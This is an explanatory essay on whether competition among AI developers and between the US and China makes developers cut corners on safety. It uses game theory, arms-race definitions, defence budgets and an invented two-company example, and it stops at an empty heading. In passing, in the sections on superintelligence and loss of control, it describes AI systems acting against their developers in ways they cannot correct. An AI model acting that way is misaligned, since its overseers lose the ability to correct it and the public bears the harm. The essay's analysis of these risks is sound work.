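# AI Races and Safety: Why Competition Can Be Dangerous Without Weapons

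## The warning of 2018 and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence before anyone else. Politicians and journalists often call it an arms race, although private companies do most of the building and sell the results to ordinary customers. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that such a race could be dangerous even if nobody in it was making a weapon. The dispute over this warning now involves company heads and presidents, and it is mostly about whether competition makes developers less careful and what anyone could do about it.

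### The setting in 2017

The paper is dated 15 November 2017. In the four months before, governments and newspapers had begun describing AI as a contest between nations. On 20 July China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to build a "first-mover advantage" for China. It wanted Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's most advanced by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. By 2030 it wanted the country to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, up from a target of 150 billion for 2020. The State Council also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and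 it promised to attend to safety risks along the way.

Six weeks later, on 1 September, Vladimir Putin opened the Russian school year with a talk on science. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he said of AI. He also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it came out ahead, as Meyer (2017) pointed out in Fortune in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. Some outlets still took his remark about ruling the world for a plan of Russian conquest.

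Arms-race headlines followed within days. Simonite's Wired article, *For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017), began with Putin's lesson. Elon Musk tweeted that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3". Lawfare's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) includes his remark alongside a complaint about hyperbole. By 30 November, two weeks after the date on the Cambridge paper, Cohen (2017) had reported for CNN, in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*, that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, saw another "Sputnik moment".

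Stephen Cave headed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh headed the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival. In February 2018 they presented the paper in New Orleans at a conference on AI and ethics and shared its best-paper award. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of the leading AI firms, sponsored the award, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018).

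The 2018 warning was that describing AI development as a race, actually racing, and winning all carry risks. The description can help bring about a real race. A real race makes conflict between states more likely and rewards corner-cutting on safety and governance. *Corner-cutting* here means spending less time or money on safety than one would without a rival, in order to go faster. Winning could leave too much power with one group. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethical guidelines for AI, repeated the point in stronger terms, saying that the race makes technical precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

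### Two games

How serious the warning is depends on what the racers want and what they believe about one another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, has two simple models that fit this situation, and they imply different remedies.

The *prisoner's dilemma* takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. The police offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does. So both testify, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

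In an *assurance game*, each side prefers caution if the other is cautious, but not otherwise. The idea comes from a hunting story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts his partner waits for the stag, because half a stag is better than a hare, while one who doubts his partner goes after the hare.

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between taking care and racing. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's result first and B's second.

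| What A and B do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A races, B takes care | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A takes care, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 by racing if B races. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care. In the assurance game, A still does better by racing if B races, but if B is careful, A gets 4 by taking care and only 3 by racing. In both games, once both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone, but only the assurance game also has a stable outcome in which both take care.

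In the assurance game, A's better choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to take care. If we treat the ranks as amounts and call that probability *p*, taking care is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is better if *p* is above one half. If being the only careful one is much worse than in the table, say −2 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that B will take care. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better by 1 at every value of *p*, so trusting B more never makes care the better choice.

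Trust is harder to establish when there are more players. If a company thinks each of four rivals has an independent 90 per cent chance of taking care, it should expect only about a 66 per cent chance that all four will. That is enough if the company requires a 50 per cent chance, but well short if it requires 80 per cent.

The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by imposing a penalty for racing larger than the 1 a rival gains from it. Promises and inspections will not help unless violations have consequences. Rivals in an assurance game already want the careful outcome and lack only confidence in each other, so inspections and credible commitments could be enough. Race rhetoric, meaning talk of AI development as a race that someone will win, matters more in the assurance game because it can push *p* below the threshold,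 whereas players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would race anyway.

A well-known way out of the prisoner's dilemma without an outside enforcer is for the players to meet repeatedly, so that they stay careful because each can punish a betrayal the next time. This works less well in a race that the players expect to end permanently, with a winner whom nobody can punish afterwards.

Writers on AI describe races both as prisoner's dilemmas and as assurance games, often without using those names. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma when it argues that joining the race may serve each party's short-term interest but leaves humanity worse off. Musk described the pressure on companies in a remark published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't,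 they will crush you." Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum come closer to the assurance game in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that nobody, including the likely winner, benefits from racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that a state can influence what its opponent does.

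The disagreement is about the table's second row, and whether A would rather race against a careful B than have both take care. Someone who expects the winner of a race to keep control of its technology and profit from it will think A would rather race, while someone who expects a rushed system to act against its makers will think A would rather both took care. The same two companies could move from one game to the other as the evidence about that danger changes, and companies that read the evidence differently may be playing different games.

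### Other ideas the argument rests on

The payoff table includes only A and B. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as factory smoke that harms the neighbours. A developer that skips a month of testing saves that month, but if criminals then use the system to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear much of the harm. So even two companies that trust each other completely might take too little care, because they would weigh their own losses and not the hospital's.

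The usual worry between states is a *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a fight. A government that builds up only out of fear would be content with the careful outcome of the assurance game, but it cannot easily prove this to a rival who sees only the build-up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI is an especially bad case. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but measurements of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may well disagree about which of them is ahead.

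AI is also hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Economists call steam power and electricity *general-purpose technologies* because they are used in nearly every industry, keep improving for decades, and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. China's planners treated AI this way in 2017, when they listed uses for 2025 ranging from medicine and farming to national defence. A technology is *dual use* if it serves both civilian and military purposes, like a rocket that can launch either a satellite or a warhead. The planners also relied on AI being dual use, and called for "two-way conversion" of scientific results between the civilian and military sides. A rival government may therefore struggle to tell whether a large data centre serves online shoppers, the military, or both.

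*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. It may come soon after AGI because of a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces the next AI systems, which then do the research better. Researchers call a fast version of this an intelligence explosion. Forecasts vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many researchers have since moved their forecasts earlier. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change the world.

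The prospect of superintelligence matters to racers because of the advantage they think it would bring. Some writers believe that the first state or company to have it would hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A government could act on this belief without being convinced of it, and Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility could set off an intense security dilemma.

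*Loss of control* means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct. The inability to correct it is the important part, because engineers routinely fix unwanted behaviour in software. The term does not cover misuse, such as a criminal using a system that does exactly what he asks. Rendall and colleagues call loss of control a new danger of arms races, alongside the older dangers of being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war. Unlike with the older two, finishing first offers no protection against it, and a winner that rushed may be the most exposed of all.

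### The two contests in late 2026

One contest is among a few American *frontier developers*, companies that build AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Indian broadcaster NDTV counted at least ten to twelve models that they launched or updated in September 2026. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points. The firm Artificial Analysis compiles this score from many tests. OpenAI, Google and Meta came next, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

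The other contest is between the United States and China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In September 2026 President Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That month ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models, by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei's count. On 12 November 2026 Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American developers were six to nine months ahead and that the United States had roughly seven times China's computing capacity.

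That autumn Washington tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed its planned releases because it did not have enough chips, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was moving its software to Huawei chips, Tom's Hardware reported. In October Anthropic described new defences against *distillation*, the practice of training one model on the output of another. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of using distillation to catch up, which several of those developers deny.

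## Arms race, technology race and ordinary competition

People call both of these contests arms races, the one among American companies and the one between Washington and Beijing. Scholars of international relations use the term more narrowly. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) gives a typical definition: rival states compete by building up weapons, forces or other military capabilities over time, each reacting to the other. As a checklist:

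- The contestants are rival states.
- They are building up military capability.
- Each builds because the other does.

It can be hard to tell why a state is buying weapons. An army may order new tanks because a neighbour did or because the old ones have worn out. In 1979 Michael Wallace proposed identifying arms races by how fast military budgets grow, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied this test to AI. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, sometimes by 20 to 25. The test also requires that two or more countries of roughly comparable strength show such growth at the same time, and that the growth come from their rivalry and not from domestic politics. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but they commonly look for an unusually fast build-up.

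A technology race needs neither states nor weapons. It is a competition to reach a technical capability first, in the belief that being first brings a large and lasting advantage. Its checklist is:

- There is a finish line, a point at which most observers would agree that someone had got there.
- All or most of the prize goes to whoever gets there first, or the contestants think so.
- They watch one another and adjust their pace.

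Companies in ordinary market competition also watch each other and adjust, but there is no final winner, and coming second is usually still profitable. If one of two bakeries on the same street loses customers this week, it can win them back the next.

This greatly affects the value of time. Suppose a product will earn $1 billion over 20 years. In an ordinary market, a firm that launches a month late loses about $4 million. Now suppose two firms are competing, the first to finish gets the whole billion, and skipping a month of tests would raise one firm's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. Skipping the tests is then worth $100 million to that firm, about 24 times as much as a month in the ordinary market. A firm that only believed it was in such a race would make the same calculation.

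### Battleships, the Moon and a new drug

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet large enough to worry Britain. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every battleship afloat, and Germany began building its own version the next year. In 1909 the British government, alarmed by how fast German shipyards were working, decided on eight more big-gun ships in a single year's programme. This met every criterion for an arms race but was a poor fit for a technology race, because there was always another ship to build and Britain's head start with the Dreadnought lasted only about three years. The new design also hurt Britain in one respect, because it devalued the older battleships in which the Royal Navy had a long lead.

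Arms races do not reliably lead to war, although war did follow one in 1914. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), whether they do depends on the underlying rivalry, on whether existing weapons favour attack or defence, and on whether the states are reacting to each other or modernising independently.

The race to the Moon was almost the reverse. In 1961 President Kennedy set a finish line, landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out, and television viewers could see the Americans reach it in July 1969. The prize was prestige, and nearly all of it went to the first to land. The contestants were rival states that reacted to each other, and their rockets were closely related to military missiles, but a Moon landing gave neither side a weapon. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan invoked this victory as a model for AI. Arbel and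 Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that the space race had a "flag-on-the-Moon moment" and AI has none, though whether AI has one depends on what one thinks winning would bring.

Two drug firms can race for the same compound with no states or armies involved. The first to file a valid patent typically gets 20 years of exclusive rights, counted from the filing date, and the other gets no rights to that compound, however much it has spent. A firm that hears its rival is close may hurry, give up, or switch to a different compound for the same disease. The option to switch makes the prize less exclusive than it first appears. The patent holder also cannot sell the drug until a regulator accepts its trials, which limits what it can gain by skimping on them.

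### AI weapons and their budgets

States are competing to put AI into weapons, but in 2021 Scharre disputed that the build-up was abnormal. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, cited an outside estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020. That was about 0.7 per cent of its budget, which he thought was nowhere near enough for an arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest with China an "adoption competition". He explained that working out how to use a new technology usually matters more to a military than getting it first.

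A small budget share is weaker evidence against an arms race than it looks. Wallace's thresholds apply to total military spending, so an item that makes up 0.7 per cent of the total could double in a year and add only 0.7 percentage points to overall growth. By this measure, buying such cheap software could hardly count as an arms race by itself, however eagerly two armies did it. The Defense One essay pointed out in 2015 that the materials for AI weapons, unlike those for nuclear ones, are easy to get, and that a credit-card-sized computer cost $30. Scharre also describes a kind of escalation that need not show up in a budget. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its opponents may feel forced to do the same. He calls this an "arms race in speed" and compares it to predators and prey that keep evolving to outdo each other.

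In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 42 per cent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and develops drones and other unmanned systems and had received $225.9 million in 2026. It also included $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and secure data centres, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*. These two items total $84.1 billion, or 5.6 per cent of the request.

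The $54.6 billion for drones is too high as a figure for AI. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it covers "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, maintenance and training, and brings them under common oversight for the first time. The money therefore also pays for many airframes, and some of the increase may reflect a change in accounting. The funding was also far from certain. Only $1 billion of it was in the base budget (Breaking Defense, 2026), and $350 billion of the total request depended on reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress (DefenseScoop, 2026).

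Growth of 42 per cent would be far above Wallace's threshold even after inflation. But this was one country's request, and Wallace's test requires a second country's spending to jump at the same time because of the rivalry. The American motives were mixed. The Pentagon's acting comptroller justified the drone money by saying that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", a lesson from wars already under way. Yet the new group had absorbed Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific, where the obvious opponent is China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its recommendation as the largest annual defence funding in American history in real terms, but only 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average. Competition in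 AI weapons looked more like an arms race in 2026 than when Scharre wrote, but there is still little evidence that each side is arming because of the other.

For years, far more civilian than military money went into AI. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, puts investment in AI by companies and other private investors in North America at $15 billion to $23 billion in 2016. That was more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes. The Pentagon's 2027 request for autonomous systems alone is more than twice the top of that range, but private investment has also grown enormously since 2016, so this does not mean that the military has caught up. In 2021 Scharre found that private companies still accounted for most AI spending. He noted that counting their money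 would make the word "arms" even less apt, since most of it does not go into weapons.

The public figures for American military spending also omit secret programmes, and they can miss AI inside items that the budget lists as aircraft or missiles. The largest omission is probably the civilian research that armed forces borrow. The same kind of image recognition can label holiday photographs and search drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven, as Horowitz (2018) observed in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. A military can therefore gain a capability that a company has already paid to develop. None of these figures covers China or Russia, so they cannot show whether rivals are speeding up together.

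### Companies and states

The frontier developers don't meet the definition of an arms race, because they are private firms with mostly civilian customers. They do react to one another's releases, which is one item on the checklist for a technology race. The other two, a finish line and a way to tell who is ahead, are both in dispute. AGI might serve as a finish line if people could agree on how to recognise it. But according to an article from CEPA, another think tank, there are so many statistics about AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that people can support almost any claim about who is ahead by choosing carefully among them.

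Whether a company is in a technology race or ordinary competition depends on the prize it expects. A company that thinks the first developer of AGI will dominate everyone else is in a technology race, even if it is wrong. One that expects several firms to keep sharing the market is in ordinary competition, although it may release the same kinds of models at the same pace.

The United States and China are rival states, and general AI capability would strengthen their armed forces, among other things. But the United States appears more intent on racing. Its action plan declares that the country is in a race for "global dominance", while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, despite its published ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the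 US-China race for dominance largely a fiction and saying that the only real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. This seems too strong as a claim about AI competition in general, since both governments have long pursued AI leadership, but it is more plausible for AGI in particular.

The table compares these cases. A contest needs a yes in all of the first three columns to be an arms race and in all of the last three to be a technology race.

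| Contest | Rival states | Military build-up | Each reacts to the other | Finish line | Prize mostly for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German naval race | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Moon race | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drug patent race | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two bakeries | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI weapons | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Doubtful |
| AI companies | No | Mostly no | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
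| United States and China in general AI | Yes | Partly | More clearly the US | Disputed | Disputed |

### The quarrel over the name

Several writers have argued that "arms race" is the wrong term for AI. Horowitz's reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Being first to develop such a technology may matter little. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw its planes as spotters for battleships, and the Japanese and American navies turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Horowitz also expected military AI to spread quickly if it stayed close to civilian AI, and to give early adopters a longer lead if it came mainly from defence laboratories. He still used the term in *The Algorithms of August*, predicting many AI arms races, as countries adapt algorithms to particular tasks, rather than a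 single military one.

Heather Roff wrote more bluntly in 2019, in a line that Scharre quotes, that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Peter Asaro questioned the term in the title of an article that same year, *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?*

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander questions the word "race" as much as the word "arms". Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, and he got rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander says much the same of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas when the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals were left with slightly worse planes. Alexander thinks AI will resemble the stealth bomber, except in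 an intelligence explosion, when a six-month lead could become unbridgeable overnight.

He uses this exception against people who dismiss the danger of losing control of AI by calling it just another technology, but still insist that America must win the race to build it. Coming second would be tolerable if AI were just another technology. It would be a catastrophe only because such an explosion might happen, and AI's makers would then have almost no time to correct it.

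Alexander is right that these two positions fit badly together, but his examples understate the harm of falling behind. Between 1830 and 1890 output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, while in Russia, which industrialised late, it rose by 7 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. Scharre, who gives these figures, rejects the talk of an arms race but thinks nations may well be in a technology race to adopt AI across their economies. *Are the United States and China locking themselves into an Artificial Intelligence 'arms race?'*, an essay published by Cambridge University Press in late 2018, likewise argues that the best reason for treating AI as more than commercial rivalry is the long-term effect of general-purpose technologies on economies and security. So a country could lose a great deal by being slow with AI even if no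 country ever wins outright. But it would lose it over decades, and a few months of extra testing seems a short delay by comparison.

Katja Grace uses "arms race" in yet another sense, to mean a contest in which going fast is good for each contestant, at least selfishly, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that the companies say they are racing and are visibly going fast, but denies that this settles whether going fast is good for them. A developer could race hard towards a system that would ruin the developer as well as others. Whether going fast is good for a developer depends on the payoffs, which can't be determined from military budgets or release dates.

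Calling a competition an "arms race" can also affect what governments do. Haydn Belfield and a co-author warn in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, against arming in response to exaggerated claims about an adversary, as the United States did over a "missile gap" that did not exist.

But a contest that doesn't meet the military definition of an arms race can still push people to hurry. In the same article that denies there is an arms race, Scharre fears that militaries will join a "race to the bottom" on safety by fielding AI systems before they finish testing them. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), he had already called this a greater danger to each country than falling behind.

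One of Scharre's examples is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that can occur during descent. The problem later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. The case is good evidence that hurry damages testing. It is weaker evidence that competition causes the hurry, because the deadline was about funding and Scharre mentions no rival aircraft.

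Officials have both named a rival in AI and called for speed. By May 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered the armed forces to put AI into a variety of systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Arbel and Tokson expect the idea of a race to damage safety at companies too. They argue that some developers may feel real pressure from it, while others may use it as an excuse for neglecting safety. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which developers were which.

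## The argument that racing is dangerous without weapons

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn about a race for "strategic advantage", which they say people invoke "sometimes in a military context, but also more broadly". Their examples include companies competing for staff. The warning therefore does not depend on whether AI competition meets the definition of an arms race, and it could hold even for a developer that sells only office software.

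### Talk, race and victory

The paper deals in five pages with the dangers of talk, of the race itself and of victory.

Talk of a race can do harm even when there is no race, because people act on what they hear. A minister who hears that the country is falling behind might waive a safety review, even if no rival is close. *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which cites the paper, warns that people who think in terms of a race may treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them from research. It also objects that such talk presents AI research as fierce competition when it could be a cooperative global project. Contributors to an anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), also at Cambridge, think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms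 race as damaging*. Ó hÉigeartaigh later joined a study of how the technology industry promoted the idea of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on that study.

According to the paper, the race itself carries two risks: "corner-cutting on safety and governance" and conflict. Governance covers the rules and oversight that outsiders apply to developers, and a race can weaken it without anyone repealing a law. For instance, Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the dangers. Conflict is mainly a risk between states, and it soon involves weapons. Any two competing developers can cut corners, so the claim that racing is dangerous without weapons depends mostly on corner-cutting.

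Developers can become less careful by accepting more risk, even if they spend as much time and money on tests as before. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) lists the 2018 paper among many critiques of the AI arms race and says that none of them deals with shifting risk thresholds, meaning changes in how much risk people will accept. A company could keep its safety budget intact, run every test it had planned, find a serious fault, and release the system anyway because a rival was about to release one. Rendall and colleagues worry that government officials might likewise tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

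Victory is dangerous because the winner might gain so much. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, quotes the paper's phrase "winner takes all mentality" in an essay on AI nationalism. If people with that mentality are right about the prize, one company or government would gain power over everyone else without their consent. Later writers have examined this danger in more detail. In *The Manhattan Trap*, for example, Katzke and Futerman (2024) fear that a race to superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy, even in the country that won.

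The paper gives evidence that a competition was under way. Research groups in industry were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. Both facts were public in 2017, and they support the paper's claim that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy". They do not show that anyone had tested a system less thoroughly as a result. The paper calls the dangers "potential risks" and bases its argument for them on the incentives that a race creates. That was reasonable for a warning, but we cannot tell from the paper alone how large the dangers are.

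### A part for researchers

The paper also discusses what AI researchers could do about these risks and, briefly, other ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI that might "foster collaboration and responsible progress". Its evidence suggests one reason researchers might have influence. If good ones are scarce, a company that cannot easily replace an engineer has some reason to listen when she objects to a release date.

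The idea that researchers should restrain the race had already appeared in the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines from 2017. Under the principle on race avoidance, teams should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Conn (2017) collected reactions to this principle in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* Susan Craw, a professor of AI, supported it but thought it would be difficult to police and would depend on people accepting it. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought a shared research culture had to come first, and he had argued that AI lacked one because its researchers came from so many fields. Susan Schneider, another philosopher, expected trouble from countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy.

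Ó hÉigeartaigh was more concrete in slides on a possible race to AGI, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. In his ideal world, AGI would be safe, controlled and developed through global cooperation, and people everywhere would be convinced that they would share in the benefits. He suggested models for a joint development project and a global agreement on benefits for discussion, and asked what would be "good enough". He also listed alternatives to the "arms race" framing as a topic, so he still regarded the framing as an open question a year after the paper.

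Describing AI development as something other than a race could change what people believe about it, but a company that loses customers whenever it waits would still lose them. Reframing therefore addresses the danger of race rhetoric better than the danger of corner-cutting, unless companies are wrong about what they would lose by waiting.

### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument about corner-cutting is this:

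1. Developers believe that whoever arrives first will gain most.
2. Safety work costs time.
3. Part of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people other than its developer.
4. Nobody can compel all the rivals to be careful.
5. Therefore each developer is less careful than all of them would wish.

None of these premises involves weapons, states, or hostility between the rivals. The drug firms racing for a patent fit the first three premises quite well, but not the fourth, because they have a regulator. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes a similar point about AI, tracing the danger partly to the technology and partly to "competitive pressures that encourage insidious choices". If the rivals were building weapons, fear of what the other might do with them would give each another reason to hurry, but they already have enough reason without weapons.

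The premises alone do not establish the conclusion. For the argument to work, the value of being first must also exceed what the developer expects to lose by releasing a faulty system.

### Two companies with the same product

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each finished an AI assistant that books travel and pays bills. Each can release its assistant now or spend two months testing it first. The figures are invented:

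- The market is worth $100 million in profit. If the companies release at the same time, they get $50 million each. If one is two months earlier, it gets $80 million and the other gets $20 million.
- Testing costs a company $3 million.
- An untested assistant has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, such as sending thousands of payments to fraudsters. Testing reduces this to 2 per cent.
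- An accident costs the company that made the assistant $100 million and costs other people $400 million.

On average, accidents caused by an untested assistant cost its maker $10 million and other people $40 million. Testing reduces these costs to $2 million and $8 million. The table gives the average results in millions of dollars.

| What the companies do | Alder's profit | Birch's profit | Harm to others |
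|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 45 | 45 | 16 |
| Alder releases now, Birch tests | 70 | 15 | 48 |
| Alder tests, Birch releases now | 15 | 70 | 48 |
| Both release now | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If Alder had no competitors, it would test its flight-booking assistant before release, because it would make $95 million with testing and $90 million without. With Birch in the market, Alder makes $25 million more by releasing now without testing, whatever Birch does. Birch is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both release untested assistants. Each makes $5 million less than if both had tested, and the average harm to other people is five times as high.

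The companies do badly here even if we ignore the harm to others, so competition alone can make them careless. But a company without competitors can also be careless if other people bear much of the harm. Suppose that testing cost $10 million instead of $3 million. A company with no rival would then skip it, because testing would save the company only $8 million in accidents, although it would spare other people another $32 million. Ending the race would not make the company test in that case. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long-standing literature in which both externalities, such as this harm to others, and competition lead to greater risk-taking, and notes that together they can produce a race to the bottom. Researchers have since studied versions of this trade-off using mathematical models and experiments.

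### Is being first worth so much?

Alder and Birch skip their tests because a two-month head start is worth $30 million. If it were worth less than $5 million, both would test. An essay in Lawfare gives reasons to think that head starts in AI are worth little. Knowledge about AI is "leaky", and rivals quickly copy, distil or reverse-engineer the leader's work, so racing ahead often speeds up the rivals too. Network effects make a product more useful as more people use it, and AI products have few of them. They help to keep people on a social network that their friends use, but a customer can switch AI assistants without consulting anybody.

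Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that a mistaken belief in a large prize is enough to make a developer hurry. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slides include the line "Beliefs matter" next to questions about whether an AGI race would have room for many winners and whether anyone could gain an unassailable lead. Even the Lawfare essay says that thinking of AI as a race rewards speed over caution and "corrodes safety".

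This reply saves the argument, but it also suggests a remedy. If the belief is false, evidence that rivals catch up quickly might persuade companies to test more.

The belief does not have to be about a permanent victory, either. Musk's fear that a competitor would crush any company that did not race is about falling behind, and in the example the company that comes second still makes a profit. A head start only has to be worth more to a developer than its own stake in safety, which could be true even for two ordinary software companies.

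### Does safety really slow a company down?

John Havens, an executive director with IEEE, an association of engineers, told Conn that a company that cuts corners on safety is "also cutting innovation". He argued that a company can find ways to make a better product and earn more trust by asking how an AI system will affect everyone who comes into contact with it. If he is right, those gains might cover the cost of testing.

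Some safety work surely does pay for itself. Alder will check that its assistant does not regularly pay the wrong bill, because customers would notice in the first week. They are much less likely to notice whether Alder has checked for a rare fault, or for one that would mainly hurt strangers, but they can all see which assistant came out first. In the example, testing would have to bring Alder $25 million in extra profit to make up for the head start, and customers would have to believe Alder's claims about tests they could not observe. So the second premise holds best for safety work that buyers cannot see or have no reason to pay for.

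It is also uncertain how much a delay improves safety. *International Races for Risky Technologies* quotes Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who predicted in 2018 that the riskiest periods would come immediately after AI made something new possible. They thought errors and misunderstandings were relatively likely during this "break-in period" and expected the risk to fall with time and technical progress. This supports the premise, since a developer under pressure may release its system before that period is over. But some faults appear only when people use a system, and two more months in the laboratory might not reveal them. A careful developer would look for those faults by releasing the assistant to a few customers first and expanding slowly. That would also take time, during which Birch could sign up the remaining customers.

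### Would an accident hurt its maker most?

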